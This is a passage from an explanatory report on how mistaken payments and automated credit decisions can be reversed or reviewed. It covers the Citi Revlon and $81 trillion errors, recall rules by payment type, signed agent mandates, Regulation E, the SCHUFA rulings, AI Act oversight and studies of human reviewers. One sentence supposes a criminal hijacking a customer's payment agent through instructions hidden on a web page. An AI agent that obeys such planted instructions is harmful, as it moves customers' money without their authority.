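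In February 2021 the trial judge ruled for the Revlon lenders on the same basis. Each had received exactly what Revlon owed it, and the judge found that none had notice of the error. He had frozen the money in August 2020, but after his ruling he denied Citi's request to keep it frozen during the appeal, according to ABI's *Judge Says Revlon Lenders Can Access Citi’s Mistaken Loan Payment*. Citi feared it might struggle to collect the money even if it won the appeal.

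The Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022 for two reasons. First, the lenders had seen enough warning signs that a prudent person would have asked questions. For instance, the loan agreement entitled them to advance notice of any early repayment, and they had received none. Second, *Banque Worms* protects only a creditor entitled to the money at the time of payment, and this loan was not due for another three years. That December, the last holdouts agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*.

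Citibank recovered its money through new payments from the recipients, some voluntary and the rest after a lawsuit, and never revoked the original wires. The appeal ruling would help a bank whose AI agent repaid a loan years early, but it offers less protection when the mistaken payment looks plausible. Suppose a client cancels an instruction to pay a debt that is due today, and the bank's agent acts on the earlier message. This is close to the facts of *Banque Worms*, and the creditor could probably keep the money. The creditor's right to keep it depends on the debt and on what the creditor knew, so it should not matter whether a clerk or an AI agent made the error.

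### An $81 trillion error that stayed inside the bank

Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, explain how the larger error arose. Citi wanted to move $280, in four transactions, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. A sanctions filter blocked the payments, and they remained stuck even after the bank cleared them. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

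As in the Revlon case, a screen's default setting produced the wrong result unless someone changed it, and the reviewer missed the mistake. An agent using the same screen would also have to delete the 15 zeros. It might do so more reliably than a person, but correcting the screen would protect the bank whether a person or an agent used it.

Citi caught its mistaken $81 trillion credit much faster than the Revlon error, but the credit was easier to reverse mainly because it was between two of Citi's own ledger accounts, so no recipient had to agree. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* reports Citi's statement that a payment of this size could not have been executed and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving the bank.

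Gandel and Franklin report that Citi had 13 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2023 and 10 in 2024. A near miss here means a bank processed the wrong amount but eventually recovered the funds. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so public data do not show how often such errors occur or whether agents would make them more or less common.

### Who can recall each type of payment

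When a payment becomes final depends on the network that carries it. The table gives the main US rules. A sender may still recover money after a payment is final if the recipient cooperates.

| Payment | Who can recall it | Until when | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder, through the bank that issued the card | For credit-card errors, the law gives 60 days from the statement; card networks often allow about 120 days | The merchant's is not needed, though it can contest the claim |
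| Batch transfer (ACH) | The sender, through its bank, for errors such as a duplicate or a wrong amount or recipient | Five banking days after settlement | The recipient's is not needed, but the reversal can fail if the account is empty |
| Wire | The sender, through its bank | Until the receiving bank accepts the order | After acceptance, the receiving bank's, and for limited reasons once the recipient's own bank has accepted |
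| Instant payment | Nobody; the sender's bank can ask for a return | No right of recall after acceptance, usually within seconds | The recipient's bank's, and usually the recipient's |
| Stablecoin transfer | Nobody; the sender can ask for the coins back | No right of recall after the blockchain confirms it | The recipient's |

Card payments are the easiest to recover because of the *chargeback*, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. The merchant generally bears the loss on purchases made without a physical card, which would include most purchases by agents, according to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a report from the non-profit research centre FinRegLab. But a chargeback needs a valid ground, such as an unauthorised payment or goods that never arrived. If an agent orders the wrong shoes and the merchant delivers them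 as ordered, the customer may have only the merchant's returns policy to rely on.

ACH, the US network for batch transfers, carries payments such as salaries and bills in files that banks exchange several times a day. A company can remove a mistaken payment before its bank sends the file. Afterward, it can use the reversal procedure only for errors listed in the network's rules. It could not use the procedure to dispute the quality of a supplier's work if its agent had paid the correct amount to the intended supplier. Consumers have separate protection against unauthorised withdrawals, which their bank can generally return within 60 days.

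Instant payments remove most of this time. On the two main US networks, FedNow and RTP, a payment becomes final once the recipient's bank accepts it. The sender's bank can request a return, but nobody has to grant it. This finality helps sellers who want to ship goods immediately, but it leaves senders almost no chance to catch a mistake after releasing a payment.

*Stablecoins* are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Quick and colleagues report substantial interest in using them for payments by agents, because they move across borders in real time without card fees. Nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer, but the issuers of some stablecoins can freeze the coins at an address, typically in response to a crime or a court order. Freezing stops the recipient from spending the coins but does not return them to the sender, and an issuer has little reason to freeze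 coins over an ordinary mistake.

An institution can therefore limit the damage from an agent's errors by choosing how the agent pays. For example, it might let the agent send instant payments to suppliers the agent has paid before, and require a card or batch transfer for new ones. Payments to new suppliers would then take longer or cost more, but the institution would have some chance of recovering a mistaken one.

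### What a signed mandate proves

Even with a recoverable payment method, it can remain unclear who authorised what. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, which is intended to provide cryptographic evidence of this. According to AP2's documentation, the problem is that payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy".

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120. Software turns the request into a structured record, which the customer approves on her phone. The phone signs the record with her private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that her key signed this exact record. If someone later changes $120 to $1,200, the check fails.

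PayPal, a partner in AP2, describes three signed records called mandates. An *intent mandate* sets conditions in advance, such as a budget and product category, so that the agent can act while the customer is away. A *cart mandate* covers a purchase that the customer approves in person. The merchant signs it to guarantee the offer, and the customer signs to accept. A *payment mandate* carries a minimal credential for the payment. Later versions reorganize these into a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, according to *AP2 Protocol Explained* by the stablecoin company Eco. Each mandate has an "open" and a "closed" form. The merchant and its payment processor also return receipts, which the parties can use with the mandates in a dispute.

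In March 2026, Mastercard announced a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and which works alongside AP2. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a way to know that an agent is doing what its user asked and nothing more. If the customer is present, the scheme confirms that she approved the cart and the purchase. If the agent is acting more independently, the merchant receives enough information to decide whether to ask her for another confirmation (The Paypers, *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*). Fintech News Singapore reports that, to protect privacy, each party sees only the details it needs, for instance to check for fraud or resolve a dispute.

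Fourez's description overstates what a signature can do. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight to San José, the capital of Costa Rica, for under $500. If the agent spends $650, the signed limit shows that it exceeded its mandate, and software could block the payment. But if the agent drafts a mandate for San Jose, California, and the traveller signs without noticing, a $480 ticket to California meets every condition. Although her signature is good evidence that she approved the ticket, it doesn't reliably show where she wanted to go.

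It also does not prove that the traveller held the phone, since a thief may have taken over her account, or that the agent chose well among the flights she allowed. Pico (2026) similarly distinguishes an authorised agent from a trustworthy one in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*. Pico's company sells a product meant to fill that gap, but the distinction still holds. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that the key question for a chain of agents and suppliers is whether every economically important step stayed within the mandate. A single signature at the start cannot establish that, so each later step needs its own record.

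AP2 also gives guidance on who should bear a loss. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a secondary summary of the specification, describes an illustrative table that treats an agent's wrong choice differently depending on whether the user approved it. That seems a sensible use of the evidence, but a technical protocol cannot override consumer law. The traveller's right to a refund still depends on the law and the contracts that cover her payment.

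### When an authorised agent gets a payment wrong

Regulation E implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) for consumers' bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If the consumer gave someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting their instructions. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given.

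Suppose a customer gives an outside agent her bank login to pay a $60 electricity bill, and it sends $600. The payment probably does not count as unauthorised, although she could argue that the exclusion does not apply because software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. If the agent is her tool, she started the transfer herself. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company access. Both readings support the position some US banks have taken on shared credentials.

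The answer might differ if a criminal hijacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access through fraud. The customer could argue that the criminal in effect started the payment, while the bank could argue that it came from an agent she had authorised. The regulation predates such attacks and does not settle which argument is correct.

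Customers have a stronger claim when the agent belongs to the bank. Regulation E also requires banks to investigate and correct "incorrect" transfers, which are a separate category of error. If a customer told the bank's own agent to pay $60 and it sent $600, the bank did not carry out her instruction. She could make the same argument if an outside agent gave the bank a mandate with a signed limit of $60 and the bank paid $600 anyway. These protections cover accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, so a company whose treasury agent overpaid would have to rely on its contract with the bank and the law on commercial transfers.

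Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. Section 10 allows an individual to cancel the effect of an error she made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", which can be any program that acts without a person reviewing each step. She can do so only if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it.

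Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act could help a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into a store's automated ordering system and sees no confirmation screen. A merchant can avoid the problem by asking her to review and confirm the order. The rule does not clearly help a customer whose own agent orders 100, because it covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's agent. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake or on her contract. The act also excludes wire transfers governed by the Uniform Commercial Code, so section 10 might release someone from a purchase without giving her a way to recall the wire that paid for it.

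Quick and colleagues describe a wider gap in dispute handling. Federal law and card-network protections generally exclude payments made by someone the consumer authorised, so she has to recover her loss from that person. This works tolerably well if the person is a relative who misused her card. If a software agent made the payment, she may have to pursue a provider whose licence terms disclaim liability and who may blame the company that supplied the underlying model. It is also unclear whether the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) applies to stablecoins, because neither the Act nor its regulation defines "funds".

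Many of the people Quick and colleagues consulted would treat a third-party agent's failure like a human agent's mistake. Merchants and payment processors would owe nothing, and the customer and the agent's provider would divide the loss. The argument for this is that a merchant that delivered what the agent ordered did nothing wrong, and that merchants who fear chargebacks have a reason to block agents altogether. The argument against it is that the customer is least able to test the agent or absorb a loss. If merchants are exempt, it seems fairer to make the provider refund payments that clearly depart from the customer's instructions, with signed mandates as evidence. The provider could then spread the cost across its users.

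### Holding a payment before it leaves

An institution can avoid many of these disputes by holding a payment briefly before it becomes final, but the hold helps only if a person or a system checks the payment in the meantime. An overnight hold at Citibank would have kept the Revlon principal in the bank until the next morning. But the routine check that found the error compared money that had already moved, so it might have found no mismatch while the wires were still waiting. Citibank would also have had to check the waiting payments.

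Holding every payment for review can cost more than it saves. In a hypothetical example, an agent sends 1,000 payments a day averaging $20,000, or $20 million in total. One payment in 2,000 is wrong, so the bank sends about $10,000 in error on an average day. It usually recovers 70% of that and loses $3,000. If a one-day hold lets staff catch 60% of the errors, it saves $1,800 a day, but delaying $20 million by a day costs about $2,740 at an interest rate of 5%, before counting the staff's time.

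Now suppose that payments to new recipients make up 5% of the total but account for half of the errors. Holding only those payments delays $1 million, at a cost of about $137 a day, and saves $900. These figures are invented, but a selective hold works better whenever errors cluster in a small, recognisable group, and worse if an agent's mistakes look just like its correct payments.

Interest also understates the harm to people waiting for the money. A one-day delay can cause an employee to miss rent or a buyer to lose a house. The bank could reduce this harm by telling the customer about the hold immediately and letting her release an urgent payment, although she might also release a mistaken one.

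The law limits how long a bank can delay a payment. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay one for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but an agent's error alone would not meet that test. In the euro area, an instant payment must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the bank receiving the order. A company that wants an hour to check its agent's instant payments must therefore hold the orders in its own system before sending them to the bank.

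## Reviewing credit decisions: the SCHUFA judgment and tests of human reviewers

A bank that pays the wrong company soon notices the missing money, but it may never learn that it refused a good borrower, because there is no loan for her to repay. The applicant usually has to raise the error herself. EU law helps her mainly by letting her ask for a person to review an automated decision. That right is useful only if reviewers correct mistakes while she still needs the loan.

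The court cases and experiments on this subject concern credit scores and similar recommendations, which a statistical model calculates from data about the applicant. None involved an AI agent.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders information about consumers' creditworthiness. Its score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan, assuming they will behave like other people with similar characteristics. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) in case C-634/21, concerns a woman, whom the Court calls OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors it had used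 or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. OQ then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score already counted as an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

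Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only when a contract with the person requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An institution that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU reads the article as a prohibition, so an institution can breach it even if nobody objects.

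SCHUFA's defence was somewhat persuasive, since a lender could in principle ignore the score. But the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

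A lender therefore cannot count on avoiding Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. If a loan officer refuses an applicant only because the score is 42 and the cutoff is 50, the score has already determined the outcome. The same reasoning could apply when one company's AI agent grades applicants for another company. If the agent belongs to the lender, the gap that worried the Court is smaller, because the lender can explain its own agent. Even so, a regulator could treat the refusal as automated if the officer only confirms it.

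The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score. If a bank's officers agree with the score 98% of the time, they may be careless, or the score may be very good. Outsiders cannot tell which from the agreement rate alone, so it is hard for them to know whether a lender's human review is real.

The judgment did not ban credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides an exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts about this, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

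### What the applicant can find out

Case C-203/22 then addressed how much a scoring company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A legal blog's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

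In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the explanation of an automated credit decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company does not have to disclose its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. If it claims some of this is a business secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The judgment also suggests that it may be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result.

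That last suggestion is the most useful to an applicant. She can do little with a letter in which the lender writes that its model "considers payment history, income and other factors". But if the lender tells her that she would have passed with no missed payments in March, she can check her March bank statements and, if she paid, show the lender proof.

A company can produce this kind of explanation from a scoring model by changing one input and running the model again. An AI agent that reads an applicant's documents and writes an assessment is harder to explain, because it may reach different conclusions on the same file and its written reasons may not match what influenced the result. A lender would have to change the input, run the agent several times and check whether the reason it gave the applicant affected the result.

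### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Without that clarification, lenders might struggle to argue that a contract requires automated refusals, because loan officers handled applications for decades.

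So far, the member states appear to oppose the Commission's change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations on 20 February. The draft appears to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed it. The draft is not law, and the European Parliament must also agree to any amendment. By June, the AI half of the package had a provisional deal and the two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The current Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand until the institutions adopt a change.

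### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The GDPR gives rights to the applicant, while the EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. The act classifies systems intended to evaluate an individual's creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. This category does not include credit checks on companies.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Reverse" here applies to the system's output, so if the lender has already sent a refusal, Article 14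 does not require it to restore the applicant's position.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on the AI half of the omnibus in May 2026, and the National Law Review reported that it entered into force in July. For credit checks on individuals, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027.

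Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A provider could perhaps meet this requirement with a warning in the manual, but reviewers who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. A large European experiment gives some idea of how much a warning helps.

### Biased advice in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each received about €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to send back to the lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would repay well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured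 men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model used neither characteristic. A parallel hiring exercise used an arithmetic task in place of the loan.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals then each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

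Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

The generic model still affected their choices. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women in practice. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also led to discrimination against Italians. Participants' own preferences affected their choices in every group, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

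Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is hardly better for applicants, because the reviewers ignored much of the good advice and still picked up some of the prejudice, despite a warning about it. The experiment cannot show whether the warning helped at all, because no group used the generic model without it.

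The setting was artificial. Choosing between two strangers in a game with small stakes is very different from deciding on a mortgage application. The reviewers also saw only six facts about each person, the same six that the generic model used. They had no extra information and could only weigh those facts differently, which left a lot of room for personal preference.

Thirteen participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the outcomes of decisions as well as testing the model.

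### Lenders who knew their customers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, found that human judgement could help. They studied 428 lenders that sold goods to other businesses on *trade credit*, which lets the customer pay after delivery, and used a scoring platform to decide how much credit to give. They randomly gave half of the lenders a slider to move the recommended credit line up or down. The others saw only the recommendation, although many already had some freedom to depart from it.

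The lenders with the slider used it, and the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended grew 18% more than in the control group. They moved credit from some customers to others, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, but did not lend more overall. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more than in the control group.

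Almost all the benefit came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. For listed companies, and for private firms with a public online presence, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. Lenders were also more likely to have written notes about the customers whose credit lines they changed most. In one note, a customer promised that "we will eventually pay you guys" because the lender had been generous with its terms. A credit model is unlikely to include that kind of information.

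The slider made payment performance worse where several lenders competed for the same customer. Lenders with the slider received more orders, so some may have accepted a higher risk to win business. Taking more risk can be good for the lender, but an override therefore does not always reflect a better estimate of whether the customer will pay.

The results come from loans between businesses over two months, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. One of them sat on the scoring company's advisory board. *Machine plus man* (2020), the final article, again reports larger falls in credit risk for lenders with the slider. The study is good evidence that people can improve on a model's recommendations when they have information the model lacks, but weaker evidence about consumer lenders whose reviewers have never met the applicant.

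### Why reviewers should not simply get the hard cases

A common rule is to let the machine handle easy applications and send difficult ones to people. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. But an application can be difficult because the file contains a lot of data that is hard to combine, or because it leaves out the fact that matters.

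People seem to be poor at the first kind. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that compared an algorithm with human underwriters on car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans' results fell sharply on riskier and more complex ones. The experiment compared people with the algorithm, so it does not show how well a person would have reviewed the algorithm's decisions.

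*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese lender to small businesses, comes closer to real review. The lender let an AI system decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. The system now recommends whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour before making the final decision. The study compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what they would have earned on the AI's terms.

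On average the officers added value, but their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. They did better when they recorded what Chen and colleagues call soft information, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why a lawsuit had arisen. They did worse at the busiest hours of the day, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when the borrower came from their own home town or already had loans elsewhere, which meant more data in the file.

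The benefit was small compared with some of the harms. Using one kind of soft information was associated with a gain of up to about 0.45% of the loan, or 1,350 yuan on a loan of 300,000. The most harmful sign of fatigue or distrust of the AI was associated with a loss of about 1.4%, or about 4,300 yuan. These are correlations in one company's data. The study also covers only approved loans, so it cannot show how often officers wrongly refused applicants.

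In July 2024 the company began to judge its officers not only by how many loans they approved but also by how those loans performed. Soft information then became more valuable, and problems such as favouritism did less harm. But fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm, so better incentives evidently do not make up for a reviewer's lack of time.

### Disagreeing at the right time

Reviewers also need to know when to trust the algorithm. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators judged loan applications with an algorithm's help. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see an explanation of the algorithm's output. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

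Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with Lu, attributes the gains to a small number of cases in which evaluators spotted what Lu calls "self-contradiction", where the factors that the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent. For instance, a recommendation to refuse might rest on factors that mostly favoured the applicant. The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually right, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Seeing the reasons did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

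Explanations did not have this effect in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, although participants could see what each grade was based on. One likely reason is that they had nothing to compare the explanations with. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports an experiment at an Asian microlender in which decisions improved and gender bias fell when evaluators had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant.

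An explanation can still make a reviewer less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to show that people have less reason to pay attention as AI gets better, so a person working with a very good system may get worse results than one working with a mediocre system. An AI agent that writes a fluent, confident credit memo could reduce reviewers' attention further, though none of these experiments tested that.

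A simple calculation shows how selective a reviewer has to be. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 from a loan that the customer repays and loses $4,000 on one that she does not. If a reviewer overturns a refusal and the applicant has probability *p* of repaying, the bank breaks even when

1,000 × *p* = 4,000 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 80%. If 40% of the refused applicants would have repaid, a reviewer who overturns refusals at random costs the bank an average of $2,000 each time. The reviewer needs to find the applicants whom the model has clearly misjudged.

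The bank's calculation leaves out the applicant. If a wrongful refusal also costs her $2,000, a correct override is worth $3,000 to the two together, and the break-even probability falls to about 57%, ignoring any harm that a default does to her. Between 57% and 80%, overturning the refusal is worthwhile overall but loses the bank money on average. A bank that trains its reviewers only to protect profits will therefore miss some worthwhile corrections, which is a reason for the law to give applicants a right to review.

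### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, makes the best-known case against such requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and add their own biases. The requirement then does harm by giving everyone a false sense of security. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

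Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies to lenders. Suppose a bank's scoring system treats applicants from one district unfairly. If a human reviews the decisions, the bank does not have to defend the system itself. It can say that an experienced officer considered every case, even if the officer had two minutes per file and saw only the score. The European experiment supports Green's argument, since human oversight did not prevent discrimination there.

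The strongest reply is that these failures depend on how an institution sets up the review, and that some errors have no other remedy. Testing that shows a model treats women and men equally on average cannot reveal that one applicant's file contains somebody else's unpaid bill. Finding that error takes a person who hears from the applicant, or a process that lets her correct the file. The field experiments also show that people can improve on a good model, so Green's doubts about human ability are too broad. Another argument for human review does not depend on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as part of fairness, and an applicant may reasonably want someone to hear her case even if the answer is still no.

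This reply does not refute Green's main proposal that institutions should justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their oversight works. The evidence suggests that a lender's reviewers are likely to help if they can get information the model lacks, can see why it reached its result, have time to think and gain nothing personally from the answer. A reviewer who sees the same data as the model and has a daily target will probably add little, and the lender should not present that reviewer as a safeguard. Regulators could ask lenders to compare the outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed decisions. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not set such a test.

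### When a correction comes too late

OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she complained. SCHUFA told the Court that it had already erased the disputed score. A ruling on the meaning of Article 22 was unlikely to help her get the loan she had wanted.

Most applicants will never go to court, but even asking the lender to review a decision can take too long. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request, and two more if the request is complex. Suppose an electrician has two weeks to buy a $15,000 van for a new contract, and his bank refuses him a loan because of a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. He borrows from the dealer at 20% instead of the bank's 8%, which costs him about $150 a month in extra interest. If the bank admits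 the error after three months, it can refund the $450 and perhaps the fee for repaying the dealer early.

If the dealer had also refused, he would have lost the contract, and a loan approved three months later would not have won it back.

### What a usable appeal needs

An appeal has to start with a reason the applicant can check. The electrician needs to know that an unpaid debt caused the refusal, who reported it and what the decision would have been without it. He can then send proof that the debt is not his. If the letter mentions only his "overall credit profile", he doesn't know what proof to send.

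The person who reviews the case needs information beyond the original score and the authority to approve the loan. Rerunning the same model on the same data will probably produce another refusal. An AI agent could help by gathering documents and comparing the names and addresses. If the agent also recommends a decision, the bank should probably have the reviewer form a view before seeing it, so that the recommendation does not shape how they read the file.

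The new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, moves EU law in this direction for consumer loans. It lets consumers ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing of their data. They can ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view and request a review of the decision. Unlike Article 22, the directive does not require proof that a machine made the decision alone. It might not cover the electrician's van, however, because it protects people who borrow for personal purposes.

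Speed matters most when the mistake is simple. A bank could promise to check a disputed fact within two working days and take longer over harder questions of judgement. It could also hold the original interest rate during the appeal, so that an applicant who wins does not get a worse offer because rates have risen. If an agent has cut an existing credit line, the bank could keep the old limit until the review is over, unless it suspects fraud. The bank would take on some extra risk for a few days, but a mistaken cut would not cause missed payments.

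The correction must also reach the credit agency, which may otherwise report the same false debt to the next lender. If the agency's software confuses people with similar names, other applicants have the same problem. Most of them will not appeal, so the bank should search its decision records for them and reopen their cases.

Appeals will still miss people who accept a wrongful refusal. A bank can estimate how many applicants it wrongly refuses by approving a small random sample of those it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. If it lends $500 each to 200 of them and 120 default without repaying anything, the test costs $60,000, less the interest from the other 80. The bank learns that its system was wrong about 40% of the sample, which it could not have learned from complaints.

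## Keeping the knowledge to take over from an automated system

A loan officer can correct an agent's refusal only if she still knows how to judge an application without the agent. The same applies to a trader who takes over a half-finished hedge after someone stops the agent with a kill switch. Staff can lose that knowledge during years when the automation works well, and nobody may notice until the staff have to do the work themselves.

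### How an accounting firm lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss of skill at AccComp, the paper's name for an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm relied on specialised accounting software, not an AI agent.

The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, but in AccComp's country the accounting rules and the tax rules can give different amounts for the same year. For a €100,000 machine, a client might write off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year but claim €25,000 on its tax return. The accountant must then record and track the €15,000 difference. The regulations give little practical guidance, so accountants learn this mainly by doing it.

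In 2008 AccComp introduced software that did nearly all of this work. Accountants entered the purchase prices and chose the depreciation methods. The software calculated the figures, laid them out like the official tax form and suggested answers to the tax office's questions. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use Excel.

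Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, which the old software had done automatically. One accountant told the researchers that staff had not known it needed doing. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to work out the correct figures.

### How reliance and lost skill reinforced each other

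The researchers began interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general in November 2016, and turned to lost skills after three experienced accountants told them they were struggling. By 2020 they had held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two managers at the software supplier. They then drew the causes of the skill loss as a diagram of loops, in which an effect can strengthen its own cause.

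The software sped up fixed-asset work, which had been slow. Because its reports were correct, the accountants gradually stopped paying attention. They rarely used a built-in function that showed the software's logic. One recalled tuning out during internal training because the software already accounted for the rules. The accountants also sent reports to the tax agency without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

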